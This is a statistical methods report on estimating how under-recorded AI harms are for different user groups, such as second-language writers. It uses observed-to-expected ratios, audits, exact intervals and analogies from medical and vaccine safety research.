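Surveys can reach people whose cases never made the news and collect details of their first language, education and disability directly from them. A general sample usually includes too few people from small groups, so a good survey recruits extra people from those groups. Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents on topics including their experiences of AI harm. It included extra people from groups that surveys tend to miss, namely people with low digital skills, people on lower incomes, and Black and Asian people.

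The method assumes that people in every group recognise harm equally well. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings for chatbot users, asked participants whether they had received or followed AI advice that "seemed incorrect, misleading, or potentially harmful". The mother in Ohio would answer no, because the dose seemed fine to her. If second-language writers notice fewer errors, their expected count (E) will be too small and their harms will look better recorded than they are.

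Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about events instead of opinions. They could ask parents whether they had looked up a dose with a chatbot, what it told them and how much they gave, then check the dose themselves. AFB took a similar approach when it asked people who had taken automated job tests whether they had enough time and whether they had to change how they used their devices. A blind applicant can answer these questions without knowing how the software works or whether it treated anyone else differently. The survey found significant accessibility barriers for disabled job seekers, even though they had taken automated tests as often as others. The results can't provide E for AI harms as they stand, because the questions also covered tests that did not use AI. Only 197 people had taken any automated test, too few to divide by type of disability.

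Rare harms are a more serious problem. In the invented example, 0.1% of second-language writers say that a chatbot's wrong dose made their child ill. On average, a survey of 500 of them would include 0.5 such people. If it found none, the true share could still be as high as about 0.6%, which would make E 300 instead of 50. Mistaken answers can inflate E just as much. If another 0.5% of respondents tick "yes" by accident or because they are thinking of a different problem, E also rises to 300, and five in six of those harms never happened. Surveys are therefore better suited to common harms, such as inaccessible job tests, than to rare ones such as poisonings.

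Some questionnaires that look like surveys can't provide a rate. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, some of them from parents, siblings or partners of the person affected. People sent these in because something had happened, so the reports don't show how many users were unharmed. They would be useful as part of O. The form asks for the affected person's age and country, which many news stories leave out.

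### Reviewing a sample of conversations

E = group's exposure × (harms found ÷ conversations reviewed)

Reviewers can read a random sample of real conversations to see what a group asks and how the system answers, without relying on complaints. This method assumes that they can recognise the harm from the transcript. Often they can't, because a parent who gets a wrong dose closes the app and the log ends there. In the invented example, the review can count only cases in which the parent came back and mentioned that the child was ill. It therefore finds 12 harms per 10,000 conversations, which makes its E 120, while the audit's is 200. If second-language writers are less likely to come back, the review will underestimate E most for them.

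Random samples also contain few examples of any particular harm. OpenAI bases its usage data on 100,000 messages a month from around the world. If one message in 10,000 came from a second-language writer asking about a child's dose (an invented figure), the sample would contain about ten such messages. If 4% of the answers gave a wrong dose, those ten would probably include no errors. A reviewer would do better to first pick out all the conversations about children's medicines, then sample the same number from each group.

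Reading thousands of private conversations about sick children is also intrusive. OpenAI's researchers do not read the messages in its usage data. The company removes identifying details and has language models sort the messages into categories. A similar system could flag wrong doses, but someone would have to check its accuracy for each group. If it caught 90% of wrong doses in fluent conversations and 60% in less fluent ones (invented figures), E for second-language writers would be a third too low compared with E for everyone else.

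### Why a model trained on the records can't check them

Estimating the expected rate from the incident database itself can hide under-reporting. A regression that predicts recorded incidents from the users' group, topic and amount of use would give every group an O/E ratio of exactly 1, however badly the database had recorded that group's harms.

This follows from how the regression works. A Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, has a coefficient for each group. The fitting procedure adjusts that coefficient until

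sum of (O − E) over all the group's records = 0,

so the group's expected total equals its observed total. In the invented example, the model learns that second-language writers have 20 recorded errors per 100,000 questions, expects 20 and finds 20. It would do the same if the database had lost all but two of the group's harms. More flexible machine-learning models don't guarantee an exact match, but the better they fit the records, the closer their ratios come to 1.

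If the model leaves out the group, the gap between the groups' ratios is hard to interpret. The regression fits one rate for everybody, 120 records per 1.1 million questions. The expected counts are then 10.9 records for second-language writers and 109.1 for first-language writers, which gives ratios of 1.83 and 0.92. Like any comparison of records per question, this gap combines differences in harm with differences in recording. If the model includes details that differ between the groups, such as spelling mistakes or the time of day, those details may partly stand in for the group and shrink the gap without making it easier to interpret.

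*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes the same fault in medicine, where many clinical models count a patient who was never tested as not having the disease. If doctors test one group less often, more of its sick patients end up in the data as healthy. Chang and colleagues call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship", and a difference between patients at equal risk "undertesting". A model trained on such data can underestimate the undertested group's risk, which gives doctors a reason to keep testing that group less.

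The practice is still common. Lagari, Farooq and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays*, studied 39,908 patients at a medical centre in Chicago. They counted patients as diabetic if their records contained a diagnosis, a high blood-sugar result or a prescription for diabetes medicine. Someone with diabetes who had never had a blood test would count as non-diabetic. The existing X-ray model they tested separated recorded diabetics from other patients about equally well among Black, Latino and White patients. But, as Bernhardt and colleagues warned, equal accuracy against such records does not show that the records are equally complete for each group. Developers make the same assumption when they train a model on incident reports and treat every conversation without a report as harmless.

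Chang and colleagues prove that undertesting does not always make a model less accurate for one group than another. If two groups have the same characteristics and the same risk, the model ranks patients equally well in both. An expected count from such a model would be too low by the same proportion for each group, so it could still be used to compare them. But this assumes, as a transferred rate does, that the groups suffer equal harm. When the groups' characteristics differ, the proof covers cases in which doctors undertest the group at lower risk. The worrying case for AI is the reverse, in which the people who suffer more harm also report less of it.

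### Correcting for uneven testing

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues' correction avoids this problem by using the history of tests as well as the diagnoses. It is based on a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unobserved states from observed signals. The states are no disease, early disease and late disease. The signal at each point in time is a negative test, a positive test at either stage, or no test. The model uses the pattern of tests and the stage at diagnosis to estimate how fast the disease progresses and how often doctors test each group. It then estimates how many people in the less-tested group would have a diagnosis if doctors had tested them as often as the reference group.

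That last number is almost exactly what we need to look for under-reporting. E would be the number of records a group would have if it kept its own rate of harm but had the reference group's recording probability. Dividing O by E would then give the ratio of the group's recording probability to the reference group's, even if we knew neither probability.

The correction assumes that the disease can only get worse, that it progresses equally fast in everyone, and that tests are never wrong. It also assumes that the testing rate for each group and stage stays the same over time, and that late disease is discovered equally quickly in both groups. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues deliberately violated some of these assumptions in simulations of 50,000 patients, where a ratio of 1 means that the correction worked.

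| Simulation | O/E ratio in the less-tested group after correction |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.01 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.20 |
| Disease progresses faster in the less-tested group | 0.90 |
| Some people already have undiagnosed disease at the start | 1.01 |

Even modestly imperfect tests left more than half of the original error in place, since the uncorrected ratio in that simulation was 1.33.

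They also applied the method to kidney disease in 123,460 people in Britain. For people without diabetes, whom doctors test much less often, the O/E ratio improved from 1.55 to 1.01. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "observed" cases in that ratio included ones that the hidden Markov model had filled in. The 1.01 shows that the final prediction model is consistent with the correction, which could itself be wrong. The method's estimate of the average time from early to late disease, about four years, is more reassuring because it is in line with other studies.

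An incident database lacks the data for this correction because it records cases in which somebody found harm, but not the conversations that somebody checked and found harmless, which are the equivalent of negative tests. Many AI harms also don't progress; for example, a child either got a double dose or didn't. The method might suit growing dependence on a companion chatbot, if the developer regularly checked a sample of users in every group and kept all the results. Even then, it would have to assume that severe cases surface equally often whatever the user's language or income, and there is little in the news databases to support that assumption.

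### Four million bad replies and six cases

Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm, with its estimate of about 4 million bad responses in 2025, comes closest to a published expected count for an AI harm. They built it from public figures in three steps:

1. They estimated how many people in the United States used chatbots each week, from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI services and the roughly 18% of its users who are American. The total rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
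2. They multiplied this by 0.15%, the share of weekly users whose conversations, according to OpenAI, contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
3. They multiplied the result by the share of bad responses, which fell from 60% to 20% in August 2025 and to 8% in October.

These steps give about 130,000 bad responses in both the first and last months, because the fall in the failure rate almost exactly offset a sevenfold rise in users. The result depends heavily on the 60% figure, which comes from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations. The failure rate in ordinary conversations about suicide was probably lower.

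For the same year, the AI Incident Database held six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts that matched the question. Dividing these six people by 4 million responses has the same flaw as the earlier comparison with the OECD monitor's records, because the two numbers count different things. The responses also don't each carry a separate risk, since some of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

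To make E comparable with the observed count, the analyst would have to multiply the 4 million by the chance that a bad response leads to an injury. If that chance were one in 100,000, E would be 40 and the O/E ratio 0.15, so the database would be missing most cases. If it were one in a million, E would be 4 and the ratio 1.5, so there would be more records than expected. Both chances are invented, and the published figures give no reason to prefer one over the other.

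The figures can't provide an expected count for any particular group either, because the 0.15%, the failure rates and the American share of users are each a single number for everyone. If an analyst assigned 10% of the 4 million responses to second-language writers because they make up 10% of users, E would reflect only how much each group uses chatbots, and the analyst would again be comparing records per user. An expected count for teenagers is even harder to build. Most of the well-known deaths involve them, but the estimate isn't broken down by age, and ChatGPT's rates may not hold for companion services such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users.

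OpenAI could fill part of this gap for adults. It already classifies users by main language and, if they have given it, age. If it also published the share of each group's conversations that involve suicidal thoughts, and the share of those in which the model responds badly, an analyst could calculate the expected number of bad responses by group. The chance that a bad response leads to an injury would still be unknown, but the relative O/E ratio requires only that this chance be the same in each group.

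## Calculating the ratio and its uncertainty

Each group's ratio is its observed count (O) divided by its expected count (E). In an invented example, people who write to a chatbot in their first language (group A) ask it about children's medicine doses in 4,000,000 conversations a year, and people who write in a second language (group B) do so in 800,000. The developer's complaint register holds 60 reports of wrong doses from group A and 9 from group B. Auditors read 20,000 conversations from each group. O and E both count wrong doses, whether or not a child took them.

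| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Reports (O) | 60 | 9 |
| Wrong doses in the audit | 10 (0.05%) | 20 (0.1%) |
| Expected wrong doses (E) | 2,000 | 800 |
| O/E ratio | 0.030 | 0.011 |

Dividing B's ratio by A's gives a relative O/E ratio of 0.375. If the audits are right, a wrong dose given to someone in group B is a little over a third as likely to reach the register as one given to someone in group A.

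An analyst without the audits could apply group A's recorded rate of 15 reports per million conversations to group B. E for group B would then be 12 and the ratio 0.75. This ratio is twice the audited one because A's rate is not adjusted for the auditors' finding that B gets wrong doses twice as often as A.

### How much of the gap could be chance?

The counts are small, so luck affects them a good deal. Even if nothing about group B changed, nine reports this year could be six or twelve next year. For independent events, the variance of the logarithm of a count is roughly 1 divided by the count, and the variances of separate counts add up. Statisticians use logarithms here because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, and on a log scale halving and doubling are changes of the same size. The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where

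k = exp(1.96 × √V)

and V is the sum of the variances. With the reports alone, V is 1/60 + 1/9 = 0.128 and k is about 2, so the interval for the relative ratio is 0.19 to 0.76. It excludes 1, which would mean equal recording.

*How to evaluate the calibration of a disease risk prediction tool* (Viallon, Bénichou and colleagues, 2007) gives the equivalent formula for a single ratio, with V equal to 1/O. Both that paper and *Risk models for breast cancer and their validation* (Brentnall and Cuzick, 2019) treat E as known, which is reasonable when E is the sum of a finished model's predictions for the people in a study. In the chatbot example, E depends on the 30 wrong doses that auditors found in their sample, and another sample would have contained a different number. V therefore needs two more terms, 1/10 and 1/20.

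| Sources of error included | V | 95% interval for the relative ratio of 0.375 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.128 | 0.19 to 0.76 |
| Reports and audits of 20,000 conversations per group | 0.278 | 0.13 to 1.05 |
| The same, but with 40,000 conversations for group A | 0.228 | 0.15 to 0.96 |
| Reports and audits of 200,000 conversations per group | 0.143 | 0.18 to 0.79 |

Including the audits' error widens the interval enough that it no longer excludes equal recording. An analyst who accounted for uncertainty in the number of reports but not in E would have claimed a finding that the data don't support.

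The last two rows assume that larger audits would find wrong doses at the same rates. Audits ten times larger would nearly remove this source of error, but a much smaller increase would also help if it went to group A. The audit of A found only 10 wrong doses, so it contributes twice as much to V as the audit of group B. Reading another 20,000 of A's conversations would lower the upper limit to 0.96, whereas reading another 20,000 of B's would leave it at about 1.0. Because its failures are rarer, the reference group often needs a larger sample than the group that causes concern.

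Exposure figures also need an error bar. Mengesha and colleagues express this uncertainty as a factor u, where the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. Each factor adds (ln u / 1.96)² to V. If u is 1.5 for the number of conversations in each group, and the two errors are independent, the interval widens to between 0.12 and 1.22 with the original audits and to between 0.15 and 0.96 with the audits of 200,000.

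These factors can noticeably change a conclusion. In Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm, the central estimates showed harm per conversation falling while use grew. The researchers then assumed uncertainty factors of two for the harm estimates and 1.5 for the exposure estimates, and simulated the possible results. Only 58.6% of the simulations showed this same pattern, and 31.6% were too close to call. The reliability of these percentages depends on the uncertainty factors, which the researchers chose by rough judgement.

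None of these intervals accounts for systematic error in the expected rate. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, an experiment with vaccine records, compared observed and expected counts for health problems that the vaccines do not cause. The correct answer was always "no difference", but most analyses raised false alarms for between 20% and 100% of these problems, even in large databases. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the error but did not remove it. Recalibrating the results against these same problems brought false alarms down to the intended rate, but the analyses then missed more of the true effects. In the chatbot example, reading 200,000 conversations would not correct the error if auditors consistently misjudged second-language writers' questions.

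### Exact intervals for small counts

The log formula is a poor approximation for very small counts. For a single report, it gives an interval of 0.14 to 7.1 reports, while an exact interval, calculated directly from the Poisson distribution, runs from 0.03 to 5.6. For nine reports, the exact lower limit is the long-run average at which nine or more reports would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the exact upper limit is the average at which nine or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

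Published tables make it unnecessary to do this calculation by hand. The *Indiana Infant Mortality Report* has a table of multipliers for every count from 1 to 99, and the CDC, the US public health agency, publishes a similar table for deaths. For nine reports the multipliers are 0.457 and 1.898, which give an interval of 4.1 to 17.1 reports, compared with 4.7 to 17.3 from the log formula. For 60 reports the two methods nearly agree, with the multipliers giving 45.8 to 77.2 and the log formula giving 46.6 to 77.3.

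The analyst can also calculate an exact interval for the relative ratio by treating the total of 69 reports as fixed and finding which shares for group B are compatible with 9 out of 69. This gives 0.16 to 0.76 instead of 0.19 to 0.76. Exact intervals are worth using whenever a count is below about 20, and they are essential when a count is zero, because the approximate method divides by the count.

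An exact interval for the reports still treats E as known. Applying the same multipliers to the audits gives a range for E of about 960 to 3,700 for group A and about 490 to 1,240 for group B. In this example, including the audits' error matters far more than using an exact interval for the reports.

### When one news story produces thirty reports

Both methods assume that each report arrives independently of the others. Publicity breaks this assumption, and Serradell and colleagues think it prompted extra reports about COVID-19 vaccines. A television story about a chatbot's dosing errors could bring in reports from parents who had seen a wrong dose months earlier and thought no more about it.

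Suppose that 30 of group A's 60 reports came in the week after such a story. They may all describe real and separate errors, so they belong in O. But one editor's decision to run the story determined whether the register received all 30 or none, so the formula should treat them as a single event.

*Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality* deals with the same kind of clustering in injury deaths, where one car crash can kill several people. For clustered counts, the analyst replaces 1/O with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by O². Group A has 30 single reports and one cluster of 30, so the sum is 30 × 1² + 30² = 930. Dividing by 60² gives 0.258 instead of 0.017, which means the 60 reports are about as informative as four independent ones. Even with a perfect audit, the interval for the relative ratio would be 0.11 to 1.23.

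The analyst should also calculate the ratio without the cluster. Group A would then have 30 reports, its O/E ratio would fall to 0.015, and the relative ratio would rise from 0.375 to 0.75. The 0.375 figure describes what happened that year, when A's errors were much better recorded than B's. The 0.75 figure is a better guide to an ordinary year, and it suggests that much of the gap came from a story that group B may not have seen.

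### Testing many groups at once

An analyst with a complaint register will probably want to compare twenty languages rather than two groups. If recording were equal in all of them and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one language looked significantly low by chance. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, this changes 1.96 to 3.02 in the formula for k and widens group B's interval from the reports alone from 0.19–0.76 to 0.13–1.1.

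The comparisons aren't independent, because they all use group A as the reference. If the auditors happened to find too few wrong doses in group A, its O/E ratio would be too high, and that single sampling error would make every other group look under-reported.

A single test can check whether the groups' ratios differ at all before anyone picks out the lowest. Brentnall and Cuzick calculate (O − E)²/E for each group, add the results and compare the total with a chi-square distribution. Here, E must be the number of reports each group would have if recording were equal. Dividing the 69 reports in proportion to expected wrong doses gives 49.3 for group A and 19.7 for group B. The total is 8.2, and one at least that large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time if the audits were exact. Brentnall and Cuzick warn that the test loses power as the number of groups grows and doesn't show which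 groups account for the difference. In a large enough dataset it will reject any model, since no model is exactly right.

The number of possible groups grows quickly when an analyst combines language with age, education and disability. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether a risk model is wrong for any subgroup, without requiring the analyst to list the subgroups in advance. The test uses part of the data to predict where the model's errors will be largest, then ranks the remaining cases by predicted error and checks whether the actual errors are concentrated at one end of that ranking. This more than doubled the chance of detecting a problem in a model that predicts deaths. To use the test here, the analyst would need conversation-level data from the developer, and a positive result would not show whether the model or the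 records were wrong.

In early 2021, some vaccine manufacturers' monthly reports contained about 300 O/E ratios covering 45 kinds of health problem. By late 2023, they contained more than 600. Some ratios were above 1, but the companies' investigations didn't confirm that a vaccine had caused any of the problems. Serradell and colleagues want companies and regulators to agree beforehand on case definitions, data sources and the minimum number of cases. An analyst of AI harms could similarly publish the list of user groups before looking at the reports.

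Looking at fewer groups also risks missing a problem. The manufacturers' early O/E analyses showed no excess of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. The excess appeared only when they separated the results by age and sex, after Israeli health officials had noticed cases in young men. A ratio for all second-language writers could similarly hide a severe problem among speakers of one language. Splitting a group makes sense when somebody has a specific reason to suspect a problem, such as a complaint from a community clinic.

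With many groups, the analyst can also measure how much their ratios vary beyond what chance would produce. *Stafford Hospital*, in Significance, gives an example from English hospital trusts, where statisticians compare recorded deaths with an expected number. Limits that allowed only for chance marked 34 trusts as having too many deaths. After the statisticians allowed for the extra variation between trusts, only 10 remained. This adjustment reduces false alarms caused by ordinary differences that the model leaves out. However, it could also hide under-reporting, because if many groups' harms are under-recorded to different degrees, the method will treat that variation as normal.

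### Groups too small to judge

Some groups have too few reports for any statistical method to help. Suppose a third group has 100,000 conversations and the same audited failure rate as group B, so that E is 100. If its wrong doses were as likely to be reported as group A's, the register should hold about three reports, but there is a 5% chance that it would hold none. The exact upper limit for a count of zero is 3.7, which gives an O/E ratio of up to 0.037, higher than A's 0.030. So finding no reports wouldn't show that this group's errors are less well recorded than A's.

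Drug-safety researchers often add 0.5 to both counts so that a single report can't produce an extreme ratio. *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, a study of a cancer drug's effects on the heart, uses the formula

(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)

where E is an expected number of reports. For the third group, this means using the three expected reports, not the 100 expected wrong doses, and the result is 0.14 instead of zero. *Cardiovascular Toxicity of Carfilzomib* explains that the adjustment protects against spurious findings, since ratios for rare events swing widely by chance. But it always pulls the ratio towards 1, and it does so most strongly for the smallest groups. In a search for missing reports, small minorities would look better served simply because they are small.

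It is more honest to say there are too few reports to judge. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, another cancer-drug study, labels a comparison "sparse" if either side has fewer than five reports. The US National Center for Health Statistics used to be stricter, withholding birth and death rates based on fewer than 20 events. It now applies a minimum count together with a limit on the width of the interval (Parker, Talih and colleagues, 2023, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*). Group B's nine reports would have been too few under the old rule. The centre also withholds some counts below 10 to protect privacy, which could matter for a handful of reports about sick children in a small language community.

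An analyst can get larger counts by adding up several years of reports. Three years at nine reports a year would give 27, with an exact interval of 17.8 to 39.3. The analyst would have to calculate E separately for each year, because an audit from 2024 is weak evidence about a chatbot in 2026.

### How wrong would the audit have to be?

Suppose that larger audits confirm the relative ratio of 0.375. A sceptic could still argue that the auditors overstated group B's failure rate, so the analyst can calculate how large that error would need to be. To explain the whole gap, the auditors would have to have overstated B's rate, relative to A's, by a factor of about 2.7 (1 divided by 0.375). They found that B gets wrong doses twice as often as A. If harms were recorded equally in both groups, the true figure would be 0.75 times as often, which means that second-language writers would get wrong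 doses less often than everyone else.

A smaller error would make the result inconclusive. With audits of 200,000 conversations, the upper limit of the interval is 0.79, so if B's expected count were overstated by a factor of about 1.3 relative to A's, the corrected limit would be 1. Several modest errors can also combine into a large one. Suppose reviewers marked too many of B's answers as wrong, the sample contained too many difficult questions, and the exposure estimate was too high. If each of these inflated B's expected count by 40% relative to A's, the combined error would be a factor of 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7. The analyst should therefore multiply the plausible errors together before dismissing any of them as too small.

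Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend a related measure called the E-value for studies of incident databases. For a ratio RR above 1, it is

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

With RR equal to 2.67, the E-value is 4.8, which is how strong a single overlooked factor would have to be to explain the whole gap. For instance, if the audits left out voice conversations, these would have to be at least 4.8 times as common in group A as in group B, and wrong doses at least 4.8 times as likely in voice conversations as in others. The factor of 2.7 is usually more useful because it covers errors in the audited rates from any cause.

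### Bounds when nobody can vouch for E

If there is no audit, or nobody trusts it, the analyst can give the range of answers compatible with what people do accept, which economists call partial identification. If the only assumption is that the nine reports are genuine, the range is too wide to be useful. Group B could have had anywhere from nine to 800,000 conversations with a wrong dose, so the recording probability could be anywhere from about 0.001% to 100%.

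Srivastava and Sah suggest using bounds of this kind, which the economist Charles Manski developed, for incident databases. The bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. Suppose between 1% and 5% of wrong doses reach the register in each group. Group A would then have had 1,200 to 6,000 wrong doses and group B 180 to 900. B's rate per conversation could be anywhere from 0.15 to 3.75 times A's.

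For under-reporting, it is more useful to start from assumptions about harm. Group B has 0.75 times as many reports per conversation as group A, so

relative O/E ratio = 0.75 / (B's harm rate ÷ A's harm rate)

If B's harm rate could be anywhere from half to three times A's, the relative ratio lies between 0.25 and 1.5, so B's errors could be recorded much worse than A's or somewhat better. If people agree only that B's harm rate is at least as high as A's, the ratio is at most 0.75 before allowing for chance. The 95% interval for that 0.75 is 0.37 to 1.51, which still includes equal recording. To rule out equal recording at the 95% level, the analyst would have to show that B's harm rate is more than 1.5 times A's. An auditor may find it easier to check whether B's rate passes that threshold than to measure either rate precisely.

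Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They consider this a finding in itself because it shows which data are missing.

### Reading the result

*Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination* treats a ratio as low only if the upper limit of its 95% interval is below 1, and as high only if the lower limit is above 1. The same rule works for a relative O/E ratio if the interval accounts for the error in E.

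| Relative O/E ratio | 95% interval | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Entirely below 1 | The group has fewer reports than expected, compared with the reference group. Either its harms are under-reported or its E is too high. |
| Close to 1 | Narrow | The two groups' harms are about equally likely to be recorded, if E is right for both. Both may be badly recorded. |
| High | Entirely above 1 | The group has more reports than expected. Its harms may be better recorded, its E may be too low, or some reports may be false or duplicated. |
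| Any value | Wide and including 1 | There is too little data to tell. |

The table doesn't apply to ratios calculated with a transferred rate.

The second row requires a lot of data. For an interval as narrow as 0.8 to 1.25, each group would need about 310 reports and 310 failures found by auditors. Most published comparisons of AI incidents would fall in the last row, and an analyst should not present them as evidence of equal recording.

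Dividing a group's reports by its O/E ratio cannot correct for under-reporting, because the result is always the expected count used to calculate the ratio. Group B has nine reports and a ratio of 0.01125, so the division gives 800, its expected count. With 90 reports, the ratio would be 0.1125 and the result would still be 800. Any error in the audit therefore remains in the result, even though the result appears to come from the complaint data.

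Applying the multiplier to new data avoids the circularity but assumes that the group's reporting rate hasn't changed. If group B files 18 reports next year, multiplying by 89 gives about 1,600 wrong doses. The chatbot might have become twice as dangerous, but reports might also have doubled because the developer translated the complaint form, in which case the estimate would be too high.

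## Telling under-reporting apart from less harm

Larger audits could confirm the relative ratio of 0.375 for people who write to a chatbot in a second language, but the result would still depend on auditors judging both groups' conversations equally well. An analyst can test the ratio in six other ways, which the table ranks by how conclusive each can be.

| Check | What it can settle | Could today's AI data support it? |
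|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare reports with a source that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the harm | Whether groups differ in harm, in recording or in both, and roughly by how much | Yes, for a developer with conversation logs |
| 2. Count repeat reports of the same problem | How readily each group reports, without an expected count | Only for harms that many people witness |
| 3. Compare similar cases across groups | How much more harm one group suffers, if similar cases are equally risky in each | Possibly, with logs and a complaint register |
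| 4. Look at harms that are hard to miss | A gap that shrinks points to under-reporting, but one that stays proves little | Rarely, because most groups have too few grave harms |
| 5. Measure the overlap between two lists | Usually a minimum for the number of missing harms | Poorly, because the main catalogues share news sources |
| 6. Compare the severity of recorded cases | Little without other evidence | Yes, but the result is ambiguous |

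### A source that doesn't depend on anyone noticing

Hospitals ask staff to report anything that goes wrong, from a missed dose to a fall. A review cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* found that voluntary reports like these pick up about 4% of the adverse events that reviewers find by searching patients' records for clues such as an abnormal blood test.

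Reports alone can't show whose events went unreported. *Observed Versus Expected Distribution of Patient Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* compared the racial mix of patients in one department's safety reports with the mix expected from the hospital's past data. Staff filed significantly fewer reports about Asian patients than expected. But this expected count, like a transferred rate, assumes that things go wrong equally often for everyone.

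Schulson, Novack and colleagues (2020), in *Inpatient patient safety events in vulnerable populations*, studied 141,877 stays at a US teaching hospital where staff filed safety reports and, as a second source, software searched the electronic records for nine kinds of event, such as dangerously low blood sugar in a patient on insulin. The table gives each group's event rate divided by that of White patients or, in the last row, of patients who prefer to speak English. The rates are adjusted for age, diagnosis, length of stay and other differences. The figure for staff reports about Black patients comes from an online supplement, Schulson (2020).

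| Patients | Staff reports (95% interval) | Events found by software (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.96 (0.91 to 1.01) | 1.11 (1.03 to 1.20) |
| Latino | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.98) | 1.06 (0.93 to 1.20) |
| Asian | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.96) | No significant difference |
| Limited English | 0.89 (0.85 to 0.94) | No significant difference |

Staff reported about as many events for Black patients as for White patients (a ratio of 0.96), but the software found 11% more among Black patients. With the software's count as E, the relative O/E ratio is 0.96 ÷ 1.11, or about 0.86. As in the invented group B, more harm may have masked a lower probability that each event was recorded.

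The two sources cover different events, however. The software can't detect a fall or a misunderstanding, while staff can report either. Black patients might have more of the medication problems and infections that the software finds and fewer events of other kinds. Schulson and colleagues consider under-reporting more likely. They argue that patients with limited English should have more problems caused by poor communication, which would appear in staff reports, yet staff filed fewer reports about these patients. Their argument is plausible, but nobody counted the communication problems independently.

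The software, too, depends partly on staff, because it can't flag low blood sugar if nobody ordered a blood test. A group that staff test less often would therefore look safer than it is. When a nurse reviewed 237 intensive-care admissions, the software had caught every harm and 93% of its alerts were correct. But patients in intensive care have frequent blood tests, so the software may miss more on an ordinary ward.

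### Heart monitors and mammograms

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes, often comes and goes, so doctors can easily miss it. Black Americans have fewer diagnoses than White Americans even though they have higher rates of diabetes and high blood pressure, which increase the risk of atrial fibrillation. Heckbert and colleagues (2020), in *Differences by Race/Ethnicity in the Prevalence of … Atrial Fibrillation*, had 1,556 people wear a heart monitor for 14 days and compared the results with their diagnoses over the previous 14 years.

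| Group | Diagnosed by doctors | Found by monitor | Diagnosed ÷ found | Relative to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.3% | 7.1% | 1.59 | 1 |
| Black | 6.6% | 6.4% | 1.03 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 7.8% | 6.9% | 1.13 | 0.71 |
| Chinese | 9.9% | 5.2% | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The ratios in the fourth column exceed 1 because diagnoses built up over 14 years, whereas a monitor detects only episodes that occur while someone is wearing it. If monitors miss the same share of cases in every group, this error cancels out of the last column.

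Heckbert and colleagues concluded that doctors detect the condition less often in some groups. But the monitors found it in only about 25 Black and 45 White participants. By the formula for small counts, the true rate among Black participants could be from about 0.55 to 1.5 times the White rate, so the similar percentages are weak evidence that the rates are equal.

Tamirisa, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2021), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Management of Atrial Fibrillation*, compare this study with four others whose participants wore monitors or had implanted heart devices. All four found less atrial fibrillation in Black patients. The risk was 25% lower in one study of people with implanted devices and 9% lower in another, compared with 54% lower in a cohort of nearly 14,000 people. The gap therefore seems to shrink under close monitoring but not disappear.

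Both explanations are probably partly right. Genetic studies have linked European ancestry to a higher risk, which supports a real difference. Yet among people whose heart tracings showed the condition, Black patients were about a third as likely as White patients to know they had it. Analysts of AI harms should expect similar cases, where a group suffers somewhat less harm and a smaller share of that harm is recorded.

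Better data sometimes show that a low count mostly reflects less harm rather than under-reporting. Asian and Hispanic women in the United States have fewer breast cancer diagnoses than White women and tend to have fewer mammograms. Gard, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of cancer versus risk of cancer diagnosis?*, used the screening histories of 104,073 women to estimate how often detectable cancers had developed, including those not yet diagnosed. Over five years, Asian women had 0.70 times the White rate of diagnosis and an estimated 0.78 times the White rate of new cancers. For Hispanic women, the figures were 0.82 and 0.70. Most of the shortfall in diagnoses therefore reflected lower risk.

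Both groups' estimated risk stayed below that of White women even when Gard and colleagues assumed that screening was only half as good at finding cancers in those groups. This conclusion applies only to women who had been screened at least once, and it assumes that undetected tumours take equally long to cause symptoms in every group.

### Finding victims who never complained

Raval's fraud cases are a closer precedent for AI harms, because the records are complaints and the companies' customer data identify victims who never complained. The largest case had 12.3 million victims and 4,271 complaints, or about one complaint for every 2,900 victims. In eight of the nine cases, Raval found that majority-Black zip codes had 13% to 67% fewer complaints per victim than the national average. Raval compared zip codes, so the results can't show the race of the people who complained.

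Federal investigators had the customer data because they had taken the companies to court. A chatbot developer already has equivalent data. Suppose it discovers that one version of its model misread medicine strengths for three weeks. It could search its logs for every affected conversation and check how many led to a complaint. If, to use invented numbers, there were 30 complaints from 1,000 affected first-language writers and 4 from 400 affected second-language writers, the recording probabilities would be 3% and 1%. The developer would not need to estimate a harm rate, because it would have a list of the people who received a wrong dose.

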